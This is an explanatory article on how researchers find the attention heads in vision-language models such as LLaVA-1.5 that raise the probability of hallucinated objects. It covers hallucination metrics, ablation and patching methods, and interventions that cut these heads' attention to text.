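# Locating the attention heads that drive hallucinated objects in vision-language models

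## Object hallucination and how a single attention head is tested

Object hallucination occurs when a model describing an image names an object that is not in it. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a captioning model that described a photograph of a meal as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". The picture had broccoli but no fork. The error was more consistent with the text than with the image. A model that saw only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a model that saw only the preceding words of the caption predicted fork, spoon and bowl.

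Vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input, make the same mistake. The early ones made it more often than the smaller captioning systems before them. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked several of them for short captions. The open model LLaVA named an absent object in 32.7% of its captions, against 13.0% for the older system OSCAR. On average, about half of the absent objects named in captions belonged to the ten most common classes in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined objects from 80 classes.

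Statistics of this kind show when hallucination is likely, but not which part of the network raises the probability of the wrong word. Attention heads are the units that move information from one position in the input to another, and a model of modest size has about a thousand. Since 2024 several research groups have looked for the responsible part among these heads. They usually change the output of one head and measure how that affects the wrong word.

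### From the image to the next word

A vision-language model usually has a vision encoder, a connector and a language model (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Modular Attribution*). The encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, and the connector maps these into the space the language model uses for words. The mapped vectors are called image tokens. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 used in much of the head-level work, has 576 of them per image. The image tokens form one sequence with the text tokens (words or pieces of words) of the user's request and of the answer so far. The language model then generates the answer one token at a time.

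Inside the language model, each position in the sequence has a vector, and each layer updates it. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers with 32 attention heads in each, so 1,024 heads in all. At position *t*, head *h* produces the vector

$$o^{h}_{t} = \Big(\sum_{j \le t} a^{h}_{t,j}\, x_j W^{h}_{V}\Big) W^{h}_{O}, \qquad a^{h}_{t,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_t W^{h}_{Q})\cdot(x_j W^{h}_{K})}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

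where $x_j$ is the vector that the layer receives at position *j*, and $d_k$ is 128 in this model. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine the attention weights $a_{t,j}$, which are positive and sum to one over all positions up to *t*. The matrix $W_V$ turns each $x_j$ into a "value" vector. The head mixes the value vectors according to the weights, and $W_O$ converts the mixture back to the size that the rest of the model uses. The weights therefore fix where the information comes from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ fix what the head does with it.

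Most descriptions of the transformer join the outputs of a layer's heads end to end and multiply the long vector by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this is a sum in another notation. If one cuts the large matrix into blocks, one block per head, the product becomes each head's vector times its own block, added up. A whole layer then does the following:

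$$x^{(l)}_t = x^{(l-1)}_t + \sum_{h=1}^{32} o^{(l,h)}_t + m^{(l)}_t$$

The last term is the output of the multi-layer perceptron, a second module in each layer that processes each position separately. Every layer only adds to what it receives, so the vector after the last layer is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and perceptrons. This running sum is called the residual stream. An experimenter can test a single head by removing or replacing its term in the sum without editing the others. However, later layers take the sum as their input, so changing one term also changes what those layers add.

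At the last position a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the top vector into one number for each token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, $z_w$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}, \qquad \log p_w = z_w - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Only differences between logits affect probabilities, since adding 1 to every logit changes no probability. Heads act on these differences roughly by addition (there is a rescaling step before the unembedding), but their effect on a token's probability depends on where it started. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. If all other logits stay fixed, adding 2 raises a probability of 0.002 to about 0.015, and one of 0.27 to about 0.73. The rare token's log probability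 rises by almost 2, while that of a token already near certainty barely changes. The choice of scale can change which heads appear important, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed for the text-only model GPT-2 in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

### How a word comes to count as hallucinated

Before anyone can ask which heads favour hallucinated words, someone has to decide which words those are. For captions the standard measure is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in two forms:

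$$\text{CHAIRi} = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIRs} = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Their caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" describes a photograph without a bench. One of the three objects it mentions (person, cell phone, bench) is absent, so its CHAIRi is 0.33 and its CHAIRs is 1.

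To label hallucinated objects, a program splits the caption into words, makes each singular, and looks it up in a list of synonyms for the 80 COCO classes, so that "player" becomes "person". It handles compounds separately so that "hot dog" isn't counted as a dog. The program labels a word as hallucinated if its class is neither among the objects outlined in the image nor in the captions people wrote for it. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone gave hallucination rates that were too high. COCO's annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and people leave many visible objects out of their captions. Words outside the 80 classes get no label, so the program doesn't count a hallucinated candle.

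CHAIR scores also depend on the prompt, so scores from different prompts are not comparable. When Li and colleagues replaced "Generate a short caption of the image" with "Provide a brief description of the given image", LLaVA's CHAIRs rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, and the average length of its captions rose from 64.3 to 90.7. Current work tends to ask for long captions. For example, *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail" with a limit of 512 tokens.

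Partly because of this instability, Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces the caption with yes/no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?". The usual version has 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about present objects and three about absent ones. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways. Random sampling takes any absent class, popular sampling takes the absent classes most frequent in the dataset, and adversarial sampling takes the absent classes that most often appear with the objects in the picture. For example, an adversarial question might ask about a fork when the picture shows a plate of broccoli but no fork. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), for instance, still uses all three subsets.

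CHAIR and POPE measure different behaviours. In *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked the model mPLUG-Owl about commonly hallucinated objects that were missing from 100 images, and it answered "yes" more than 80% of the time. When they asked it to describe the same images, only about 10% of the descriptions contained the object it had said was present. They attribute the difference to training data full of agreeable answers. If they are right, a head that raises the probability of a wrong "yes" to a question about a fork may contribute more to agreement than to hallucinating the fork, and it may not raise the probability of the word "fork" in a caption.

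Errors in COCO's labels affect both measures. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators recheck the 5,000 validation images, which raised the number of labelled objects by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. Most of the additions were small, partly covered or crowded together. The 40% increase overstates the problem for hallucination research, because labelling one more person in a crowd does not change whether the image contains people. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked the more relevant question of how often a class is present in the POPE images but has no label at all. Of the official "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and another 4.3% were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had missed people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player and a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong, often because of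 a lookalike, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle.

An error rate of 1.7% matters here because the errors are concentrated among the words that the head studies examine. By the original labels, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, a LLaVA successor in Neuhaus and Hein's comparison, wrongly answered "yes" to about 153 of the 1,500 absent-object questions in a subset. At 1.7%, about 25 of those 1,500 objects are actually in the picture. If the model saw most of them, about one in seven of its recorded hallucinations was a correct answer. In those cases, a head that passed on good visual evidence for a half-hidden chair would get a higher hallucination score for doing so. Captions may be less affected, since CHAIR also uses what people wrote about the image.

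### Four tests of one head

Once the words are labelled, the experimenter runs the model on an image and a prompt, stops at an object word, and measures how much one head contributed to that word's probability. The four common ways to do this all keep the words already written fixed, so the comparison is for the same word in the same sentence.

| Test | What happens to the head's output | What stays fixed | Question it answers |
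|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros replace it | Image, text, and the other heads in the layer | Does the word's probability depend on this head adding anything at all? |
| Mean ablation | Its average over many inputs replaces it | The same, plus whatever the head adds on every input | Does the probability depend on what the head adds for this input in particular? |
| Activation patching | Its output from a run on a second input replaces it | The same, plus whatever the two inputs share | Does the head carry the difference between the two inputs? |
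| Direct readout | It goes straight to the unembedding | The entire original run | Does the head's vector, by itself, favour the word? |

Zero ablation, the simplest method, sets a head's output to zero. Yang and colleagues used it to switch off the heads of LLaVA-1.5 one at a time. Its weakness is that zero is an arbitrary value. A head may add nearly the same vector on every input, and later layers may rely on that vector. Setting the output to zero then disrupts those layers for reasons unrelated to the image. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 predicts which of two people receives a gift, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from zero ablation and suspected this was the cause.

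They used mean ablation instead. Replacing the head's output with an average removes what varies across the reference inputs and keeps what is constant. In their case, the average still carried the information that the head outputs a name, but not which name. The result depends on which inputs are averaged. An average over photographs of meals would keep whatever the head always adds about meals, perhaps including a constant bias towards cutlery, while an average over all of COCO would mostly lose that contribution.

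Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output on another input, rather than with an average. Zhang and Nanda describe three runs: the model processes the first input while the head's output is saved, then processes the second input normally, then processes the second input again with the saved output substituted. Suppose two photographs show the same meal, one with a fork and one without. If using head A's output from the photograph with the fork makes the model more likely to say "fork" for the other photograph, then A carries some of the information that distinguishes the two. The test can't detect the role of information that both inputs share. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied activation patching to heads in object localization and classification tasks. Outside a narrow range of layers, nearly every head had an effect close to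 zero, and a small number had large effects.

The direction of the copying also matters, because spoiling a head tests whether it is necessary, while restoring it tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two arrangements in which a head passes one test and fails the other. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, spoiling one changes nothing, but restoring one in a spoiled run brings the answer back. If the answer needs both heads, spoiling one removes the answer, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

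Direct readout involves no rerun. Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Intervene-All-Paths*, take the state of the residual stream just before the head's layer, add the head's output, apply the unembedding, and record the change in the word's log probability:

$$\log P\big(w \mid x^{(l-1)}_t + o^{(l,h)}_t\big) - \log P\big(w \mid x^{(l-1)}_t\big)$$

One pass through the model gives this number for every head, whereas ablation needs a separate pass for each of the 1,024. But the readout excludes the later layers' processing, so it misses a head's main effect if that effect is to change what a later head attends to.

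When activation patching replaces a head's whole output, every later component receives the change. If the probability of "fork" then falls, the head may have raised the word's probability directly, or a later head that depended on it may have done so. Path patching is more selective because it sends the replacement only along chosen paths. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, Wang and colleagues let its new output travel through the residual stream and the MLPs, but held the other attention heads at their original outputs.

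*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of routes. Its example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input, so the network computes $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$. The input $x$ appears four times, once for each route through the network, and researchers can change it in just one of those places. This lets them test more specific claims, such as that $f_1$ matters but does not use $f_0$'s output.

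### A worked example

Suppose a model is describing a photograph that shows no fork. It has written "A plate of food with broccoli and a", and the probability of "fork" as the next word is 0.40. Setting head A to zero lowers that probability to 0.25, while setting head B to zero leaves it at 0.40.

Zeroing head A lowers the probability of "fork" from 0.40 to 0.25, a fall of 0.15, or 0.47 in log probability. This halves the odds from 2:3 to 1:3. Yang and colleagues call the average fall in probability over many hallucinated words the influence score. A's output made the wrong word likelier in this sentence, but that doesn't show that A has anything to do with hallucination as such. Perhaps zeroing A also lowers the probability of "broccoli", earlier in the caption, from 0.60 to 0.45. Then A supports object words whether or not they are true, and a fair score has to subtract its effect on the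 true ones. Or perhaps mean ablation of A leaves "fork" at 0.40. Then only the constant part of A's output mattered, and nothing in it was specific to this plate.

Head B is harder to interpret. It may contribute nothing to the word "fork", or it may push towards it just as A does, while a later head compensates when B is removed. In the second case, direct readout would give B a positive score and ablation would give it zero, and both measurements would be correct. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 that copied the right name to the output only after the usual heads had been knocked out. Complete compensation is probably rare. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost effect, leaving a loss large enough to notice.

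### Why attention weights are not enough

Reading attention weights would take much less compute than running interventions, but the weights alone don't show how much of a head's output comes from the image and how much from the text. In the equation for the head's output, each position contributes its weight times its value vector, and the value vectors differ in length. Suppose head B puts 0.8 of its weight on image tokens whose value vectors have length 0.1, and 0.2 on the word "broccoli", whose value vector has length 2. The image contributes at most 0.08 to the output and the word contributes 0.4, so most of the output comes from the text even though most of the weight is on the image. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector for this reason.

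The numbers are invented, but the situation occurs in vision-language models. *See What You Are Told* (2025) describes image tokens that receive high attention weights although they are unrelated to the word in question. These tokens have unusually large activations in the same few fixed dimensions as the token that marks the start of a text. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports that their value vectors are markedly smaller than those of other image tokens, so a head can place much of its attention on them while they add very little to its output.

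A head's output vector may be long but point in the wrong direction. For example, two of the heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 attend to the correct name but lower its logit. Their attention patterns look just like those of the heads that copy the name.

In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared where attention heads attend with what they output in four vision-language models, though they did not study hallucination. They gave each model several images at once and a question about one of them. They ranked the heads by how reliably each head's attention picked out the right image, and again by how well a small trained network could identify that image from the head's output. Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 of both rankings. When they ablated groups of heads, those in both top 100s had the most consistent effects.

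Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, selected sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B by their attention to a relevant image region, then blocked those heads from attending to the image. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers. Sets chosen by attention from the question's words mattered more for the correct answer than all of their random counterparts. Sets chosen by attention from the prompt's last token, also a published method for finding visual heads, did not reliably do so. Changing only which tokens' attention was scored replaced about half of the 100 heads.

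## Switching off one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5

Yang and colleagues switched off each of the 1,024 attention heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B in turn and ranked the heads by how much each one supported hallucinated words in particular. The study first appeared at a 2024 workshop as *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Modular Attribution and Intervention*, with the same approach and main result. The ranking is a useful place to start because they tested it on new images, and two other groups have rerun one of those tests.

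### From whole modules to single heads

The authors took 1,500 images from COCO's training set and gave the model the prompt "Please describe the image in detail." They compared the objects in each caption with COCO's labels, counting matches as grounded and mismatches as hallucinated. Then they zero-ablated one component of the model at a time and computed its influence score, the average fall in the probability of the hallucinated words:

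$$I_c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{y_t \in \text{hallucination}\}\,\Big[P_{M}(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}) - P_{M\setminus c}(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $M$ is the intact model and $M\setminus c$ is the model with component $c$ set to zero. The image is $v$, the prompt is $x$, and $y_{<t}$ is the caption so far. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is one at hallucinated words and zero elsewhere, and $m$ is the number of hallucinated words. A positive score means the component made those words more likely.

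They first tested whole modules, zeroing either a layer's attention module, which contains all the layer's heads, or its multi-layer perceptron (MLP). On average, zeroing an attention module had about 3.5 times the effect of zeroing an MLP, although attention modules have only half as many parameters. They therefore looked for the source of hallucination among the heads.

The factor of 3.5 is weak evidence about hallucination itself because it was measured only on hallucinated words. Attention modules may matter 3.5 times as much for correct object words too. Zeroing a whole module is also a crude intervention. If every head in an early layer is set to zero, the later layers receive input unlike anything in training, and the probability of almost any word the model had chosen will fall.

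### Subtracting the effect on grounded words

Single heads raise a similar problem: like head A in the earlier example, a head may support object words whether or not they are true. Yang and colleagues therefore computed each head's influence score a second time, on the grounded words, and subtracted it:

$$I_{h}^{\text{contrastive}} = I_{h}^{\text{hallucinated}} - I_{h}^{\text{grounded}}$$

Suppose a caption names a dog and a frisbee, which are in the picture, and a bench and a car, which are not. The table gives invented probabilities for the four words with all heads on, with head C off, and with head D off.

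| Word | Label | All heads on | Head C off | Head D off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | grounded | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| frisbee | grounded | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| bench | hallucinated | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| car | hallucinated | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Switching off C lowers both the hallucinated and the grounded words by 0.05 on average, so its contrastive score is zero. Switching off D lowers the hallucinated words by only 0.02 but raises the grounded ones by 0.01, which gives D a score of 0.03. D therefore ranks first by the contrastive score, although C would rank first by the plain influence score. D is also the better head to intervene on, since weakening C would remove the dog and frisbee from the caption along with the bench. In the paper's comparison, heads chosen without the subtraction were worse targets for intervention.

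The subtraction removes a general effect only if that effect is equally large for both kinds of word, and on the probability scale it may not be. For example, a head might add 0.1 to the logit of whatever object word comes next. Switching it off lowers a word's probability from 0.50 to 0.475, but from 0.95 only to 0.945. If the model tends to be less certain of its hallucinated words, this head gets a contrastive score of about 0.02 even though it raises the logits of both kinds of word equally. Log probabilities have the same bias, so the finding that they give a similar ranking does not rule it out.

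A score of 0.02 would be large in this study. The colour scale on its map of the 1,024 heads runs from −0.01 to 0.01, which suggests that even the highest-ranked heads favour hallucinated words by about one percentage point of probability.

### Where the top 20 heads lie

The paper compares the 20 heads with the highest contrastive scores, about 2% of the total, with the 20 lowest, which it calls non-hallucination heads. It sets no threshold for what counts as a hallucination head. Most of the heads in both groups are in the middle and deeper layers of the model.

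Depth therefore does not separate the heads that favour hallucinated words from those that favour grounded ones. It seems more likely that the middle and deeper layers are where single heads have a distinct effect on object words of either kind. An early head with a low score may still be important, since it may affect both kinds of word equally or other heads may make up for its loss.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, also removed the heads of LLaVA-1.5 one at a time. The 20 most influential heads were again mainly in the middle and upper layers, most densely in the middle. They describe their score as the change in the probability of hallucinated words, with no subtraction for grounded words. The two studies agree about the region but may not have picked the same heads.

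### Cutting the text attention of the top heads

The scores come from captions that stay fixed while one head is switched off. To test whether the ranking predicts anything about captions the model writes freely, Yang and colleagues intervened on the top heads while the model described 500 images from COCO's validation set.

The top heads put most of their attention on text, so instead of switching them off completely, the researchers multiplied their attention weights on text tokens by a factor between 1 and 0 and left the image weights unchanged. Lowering this factor reduced CHAIRi, and the reduction was larger for the top heads than for random ones. Multiplying the image weights by up to 3.5 instead did not help. Setting the text weights to zero lowered the captions' BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference captions.

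To limit that damage, they made the cut adaptive. Before each new token, the program adds up each top head's attention weights on text. If the sum is above 0.4, it sets those weights to zero for that step. The head still passes on what it takes from the image, so this intervention tests only the text part of the head's output, whereas the ranking came from removing the whole output.

Applying the adaptive cut to 20 heads lowered CHAIRs from 51.8% to 29.6%, or from 259 captions with a hallucinated object to 148, and lowered CHAIRi from 13.3% to 8.0%. On Nocaps, a captioning dataset with objects that COCO lacks, CHAIRs fell from 43.2% to 35.6%, so the heads' effect extends beyond the kind of images used to find them.

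Heads with an individual influence of only a percentage point can have such an effect because the cut applies to 20 of them at once, and because the model picks the most probable word at each step, so a small change is enough when two words are close. The caption also continues from whatever word the model picked, so removing "bench" also removes the sentence about spectators sitting on it. The influence score doesn't measure any of this because it holds the earlier words fixed.

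The choice of 20 heads is a compromise between reducing hallucination and preserving caption quality. Hallucination kept falling when the cut was extended to as many as 40 heads, but after a certain point the captions got worse. The results don't show that the twentieth head is the last one that matters.

Both reruns of the adaptive cut confirm the main effect on LLaVA-1.5. Qian and colleagues measured a fall in CHAIRs from 52.2% to 33.2%, and Sun and colleagues measured one from 51.8% to 35.2%. In Qian and colleagues' tests, the cut changed accuracy on POPE's yes/no questions by at most 0.1 points on all three subsets. When they turned the same kind of question into multiple choice, accuracy on the random subset rose from 72.8% to 78.5%. The heads that promote absent objects in captions seem to have little to do with wrongly answering "yes", which fits the earlier evidence that errors in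 captions and in yes/no answers are partly separate.

The studies disagree about whether switching off the top heads harms the model's performance on other tasks. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of open questions that test recognition, reading, knowledge and other abilities, Yang and colleagues found that the model's score rose from 31.4 to 34.3. Sun and colleagues found that it fell from 27.6 to 23.5, with the knowledge score dropping from 14.5 to 8.2. The unmodified model's scores differ by almost four points, so the two groups can't have tested it in quite the same way. Sun and colleagues were also comparing the intervention with their own competing method. If their result holds, the top heads also carry knowledge that the model needs for other tasks, and "hallucination head" describes only part of what they do.

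### Shorter captions as a rival explanation

CHAIR scores improve when captions get shorter, even if the model hasn't changed. When Sun and colleagues limited the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 to 64 tokens instead of 256, CHAIRs fell from 51.8% to 20.8% and CHAIRi from 13.7% to 6.2%. An intervention that made the model stop earlier would therefore appear to reduce hallucination.

In *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) muted the 15% of heads in each layer of LLaVA-7B that attended least to the image. The model hallucinated much less, but its captions were shorter and their F1 score, which also penalises leaving out real objects, fell.

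Yang and colleagues' example captions are mixed on whether the cut simply makes the model describe less. The unmodified model describes a dog with a frisbee in 76 words and ends by mentioning a bench in the background. With the cut, the caption has 47 words and no bench. In another pair, of a man beside a motorcycle, the two captions are about the same length, and the one with the cut loses a backpack but keeps a bench. Across the COCO captions, BLEU went from 17.9 to 17.8 with the cut. On a five-point scale, three human raters scored the captions with the cut higher for avoiding hallucination (3.87 against 3.25) and slightly lower for fluency and detail (3.85 against 3.99). These scores make it unlikely that the model simply stopped describing things.

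Limiting captions to 64 tokens roughly holds length constant. Under that limit, the cut lowered CHAIRs by a quarter in Sun and colleagues' rerun, from 20.8% to 15.6%, but CHAIRi only from 6.2% to 5.7%. With 256 tokens, CHAIRi fell by more than a third, from 13.7% to 8.8%. Most of the gain in CHAIRi therefore comes from the later part of long captions. CHAIR alone can't distinguish between two possible explanations: the cut may shorten that part, or the heads may do more harm there because they have more generated text to attend to.

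### Fine-tuning selected heads and random ones

A second experiment has a stronger control. Yang and colleagues retrained a small part of LLaVA-1.5 with a loss that penalises attention to text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\log P_M(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}) + \lambda \sum_{h \in H} \log A^{\text{text}}_h\Big]$$

The first term rewards predicting the next word of the training text. The second grows with $A^{\text{text}}_h$, the sum of head $h$'s attention weights on text, for each head $h$ in the chosen set $H$. Training ran for 200 steps with $\lambda$ set to 2 and took less than 3% of the computation of LLaVA's original instruction tuning. It updated the model's final prediction layer and, within the top 30 heads, only the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends. The comparisons were fine-tuning 30 random heads and fine-tuning all the parameters.

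| What they trained | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 51.8 | 13.3 |
| Top 30 heads | 35.0 | 8.7 |
| 30 random heads | 54.4 | 15.7 |
| All parameters | 56.3 | 15.6 |

The choice of heads reduced hallucination, not extra training by itself, since two of the three trained models did slightly worse than the original. With 500 captions, a CHAIRs value near 50% varies by about two points either way by chance, so the 19-point gap between selected and random heads is far too large to come from the choice of images. The rise from 51.8% to 54.4% with random heads could come from that choice.

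The paper concludes that less than 3% of the heads are the main cause of hallucination, which is a stronger claim than the table supports. After training, 35% of the captions still contained a hallucinated object, so two thirds of the problem remained. It may come partly from the same heads, if the training didn't fully correct them, and partly from elsewhere in the model.

The random heads in the control can come from any layer, and many will be early heads whose contrastive scores are close to zero. The control therefore shows that the selected heads are better targets than a typical head, but not whether they are better than other heads from the same middle and deeper layers. Testing that would require random heads matched by layer, like the set Kadir and Sonntag used for visual heads.

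### MiniGPT-4 and larger models

Yang and colleagues repeated the scoring on MiniGPT-4, a model of the same size that uses a different connector and represents the image with only 32 tokens. Its hallucination heads were in the second half of the network. Fewer heads stood out, so the team cut the text attention of 10 instead of 20. They then extended the work to four larger models. The table shows CHAIR scores on COCO before and after the adaptive cut.

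| Model | CHAIRs before (%) | CHAIRs after (%) | CHAIRi before (%) | CHAIRi after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.8 | 29.6 | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 40.6 | 35.2 | 13.7 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 28.4 | 22.6 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48.6 | 38.8 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Chameleon-30B | 38.0 | 34.8 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 23.2 | 20.4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

Every number falls, but by very different amounts. The cut reduced the number of captions with hallucinated objects by 43% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model it was developed on, and by no more than about 20% in any other model. For Chameleon-30B and LLaVA-1.6-34B, CHAIRs fell by about three points, roughly the difference expected by chance between two sets of 500 captions, although the comparison is somewhat more reliable than this suggests because both sets describe the same images. The evidence that a few heads matter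 is therefore strong for LLaVA-1.5, moderate for Llama-3.2, and weak for the two largest models.

The paper also counts the "salient" hallucination heads in three LLaVA models: 42 in the 7B model (4.1% of its heads), 37 in the 13B model (2.3%) and 10 in the 34B model (0.3%). It suggests that larger models are better at learning correct behaviour from data, while smaller ones fall back on language bias. It adds that the comparison could not separate size from other differences, such as the underlying language model, the training data and the way the model processes the image. The 34B model, for example, belongs to a later generation of LLaVA that takes images with four times as many pixels.

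The definition of "salient" is a further problem because the threshold depends on a single head. A head counts if its contrastive score is above 25% of the highest score in the same model. Suppose a model has one head at 0.010 and forty at 0.003. The threshold is 0.0025, and all 41 heads count. If the top head rises to 0.016, the threshold rises to 0.004 and the count drops to one, even though the other forty heads contribute as much to hallucination as before.

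The colour scales of the paper's maps give a rough idea of whether this affected the real counts. They run to about 0.010 for the 7B model, 0.006 for the 13B model and 0.010 for the 34B model. If the highest scores are close to those limits, the thresholds were about 0.0025, 0.0015 and 0.0025. In that case, the 13B model had fewer salient heads than the 7B model despite a lower threshold, and a common threshold would probably make the decline between them steeper. The threshold rose from 13B to 34B, so part of the drop from 37 heads to 10 may come from how salient heads are defined, and a common threshold of 0.0025 could shrink or remove that drop.

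## Whether these heads attend to text at the expense of the image

Yang and colleagues attribute the effect of the top heads to where those heads attend. They argue that a hallucination head takes most of its information from the user's request and the caption so far, and little from the image. It therefore makes words that fit the text more likely, whether or not the object is in the picture. If the caption has mentioned a park, the head raises the probability of "bench". There is good evidence that the top heads favour text, but it is less clear that this preference causes them to raise the probability of hallucinated words.

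### Text-to-image ratios

For each head, the researchers summed the attention weights on the request and the answer so far (text attention) and the weights on the image tokens (image attention). They left out the system prompt, a fixed instruction at the start of the input, because its tokens often attract large weights although they carry little specific meaning. Text attention was 4.75 times image attention in the heads with the highest contrastive scores and 1.35 times in the heads with the lowest. MiniGPT-4's top three and bottom three heads differed in the same way.

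Sun and colleagues obtained almost the same ratios from a different ranking. Despite the description in the main text of their paper, the formula in its appendix does subtract the effect on grounded words. It then divides by the spread of the two effects:

$$\mathcal{E}_h = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{H}} \Delta P_h(y_t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{N}} \Delta P_h(y_t)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\mathcal{H}} + \sigma^2_{\mathcal{N}}}}$$

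Here $\Delta P_h(y_t)$ is the fall in a word's probability when head *h* is removed, $\mathcal{H}$ and $\mathcal{N}$ are the sets of hallucinated and grounded words, and $\sigma^2_{\mathcal{H}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\mathcal{N}}$ are the variances of the falls in each set. The numerator is the contrastive influence score. The denominator favours heads with a consistent effect. Suppose head E has a contrastive score of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in both sets, while head F has a score of 0.006 and a standard deviation of 0.02 in both. E ranks first by the contrastive score, but after the division E gets 0.14 and F gets 0.21, so F ranks first.

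The table gives the ratios from both studies and expresses each as text's share of the combined attention to text and image.

| Heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text attention ÷ image attention | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, highest scores | 4.75 | 83% |
| Yang and colleagues, lowest scores | 1.35 | 57% |
| Sun and colleagues, top 20 | 5.1 | 84% |
| Sun and colleagues, average head | 2.4 | 71% |
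| Sun and colleagues, bottom 20 | 1.5 | 60% |

All the groups of heads give text more than half of their attention. The preference is stronger per token, because the image has 576 tokens and the text usually has far fewer. With 70 text tokens, even a text-to-image attention ratio of 1.35 means an average text token gets 11 times the weight of an average image token. Heads in this model therefore normally favour text, and the top heads do so more than most.

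The size of the difference in text attention depends on the comparison group. Sun and colleagues' score can be negative, and the lowest scores belong to heads that support grounded words more than hallucinated ones. They call their bottom 20 heads "hallucination-insensitive" and say that removing them has little or no effect, but a head with no effect scores zero, which puts it somewhere in the middle of the ranking. The ratios of 1.35 and 1.5 therefore probably reflect the heads that do most for correct object words. Compared with the average head, the top 20 give text 13 percentage points more attention, about half the gap between the top and bottom 20.

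The scoring method may explain part of that gap. A head that brings evidence from the image will usually support a dog that is in the picture more than a bench that isn't, so its contrastive score will be low. Heads that rely on the image therefore collect at the bottom of the ranking, leaving fewer at the top. This would produce a difference in ratios even if attention to text did no harm. The average head is a fairer comparison, but the average includes the early layers, which contain few of the top heads. Heads with scores near zero from the same layers as the top heads would be a better comparison.

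Yang and colleagues point out that attention to text isn't enough to make a head a hallucination head. Head 4 in layer 31 of LLaVA-1.5-7B relies heavily on text but does not influence hallucination. They suggest that such heads keep the language fluent, and they call the preference for text a symptom of hallucination heads rather than a criterion for finding them. Choosing heads by their text attention would include head 4, whereas the ablation is meant to find heads that influence hallucination.

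### Resemblance to the base language model

LLaVA-1.5-7B started from Vicuna-7B, a text-only language model. Yang and colleagues suspected that the top heads had kept their attention patterns from that model. To check, they gave Vicuna the same request and caption, with one placeholder token where the image would be. They compared how each head in the two models distributed its attention among the caption's words.

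They compared attention maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional and 0 when they do not overlap. The similarity was 0.84 for the head with the highest contrastive score and 0.63 for the head with the lowest. In MiniGPT-4, whose base model is Llama-2-7B, the corresponding values were 0.93 and 0.59. Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison between LLaVA and Vicuna, averaging over 20 heads per group, and found a smaller gap, 0.81 against 0.69.

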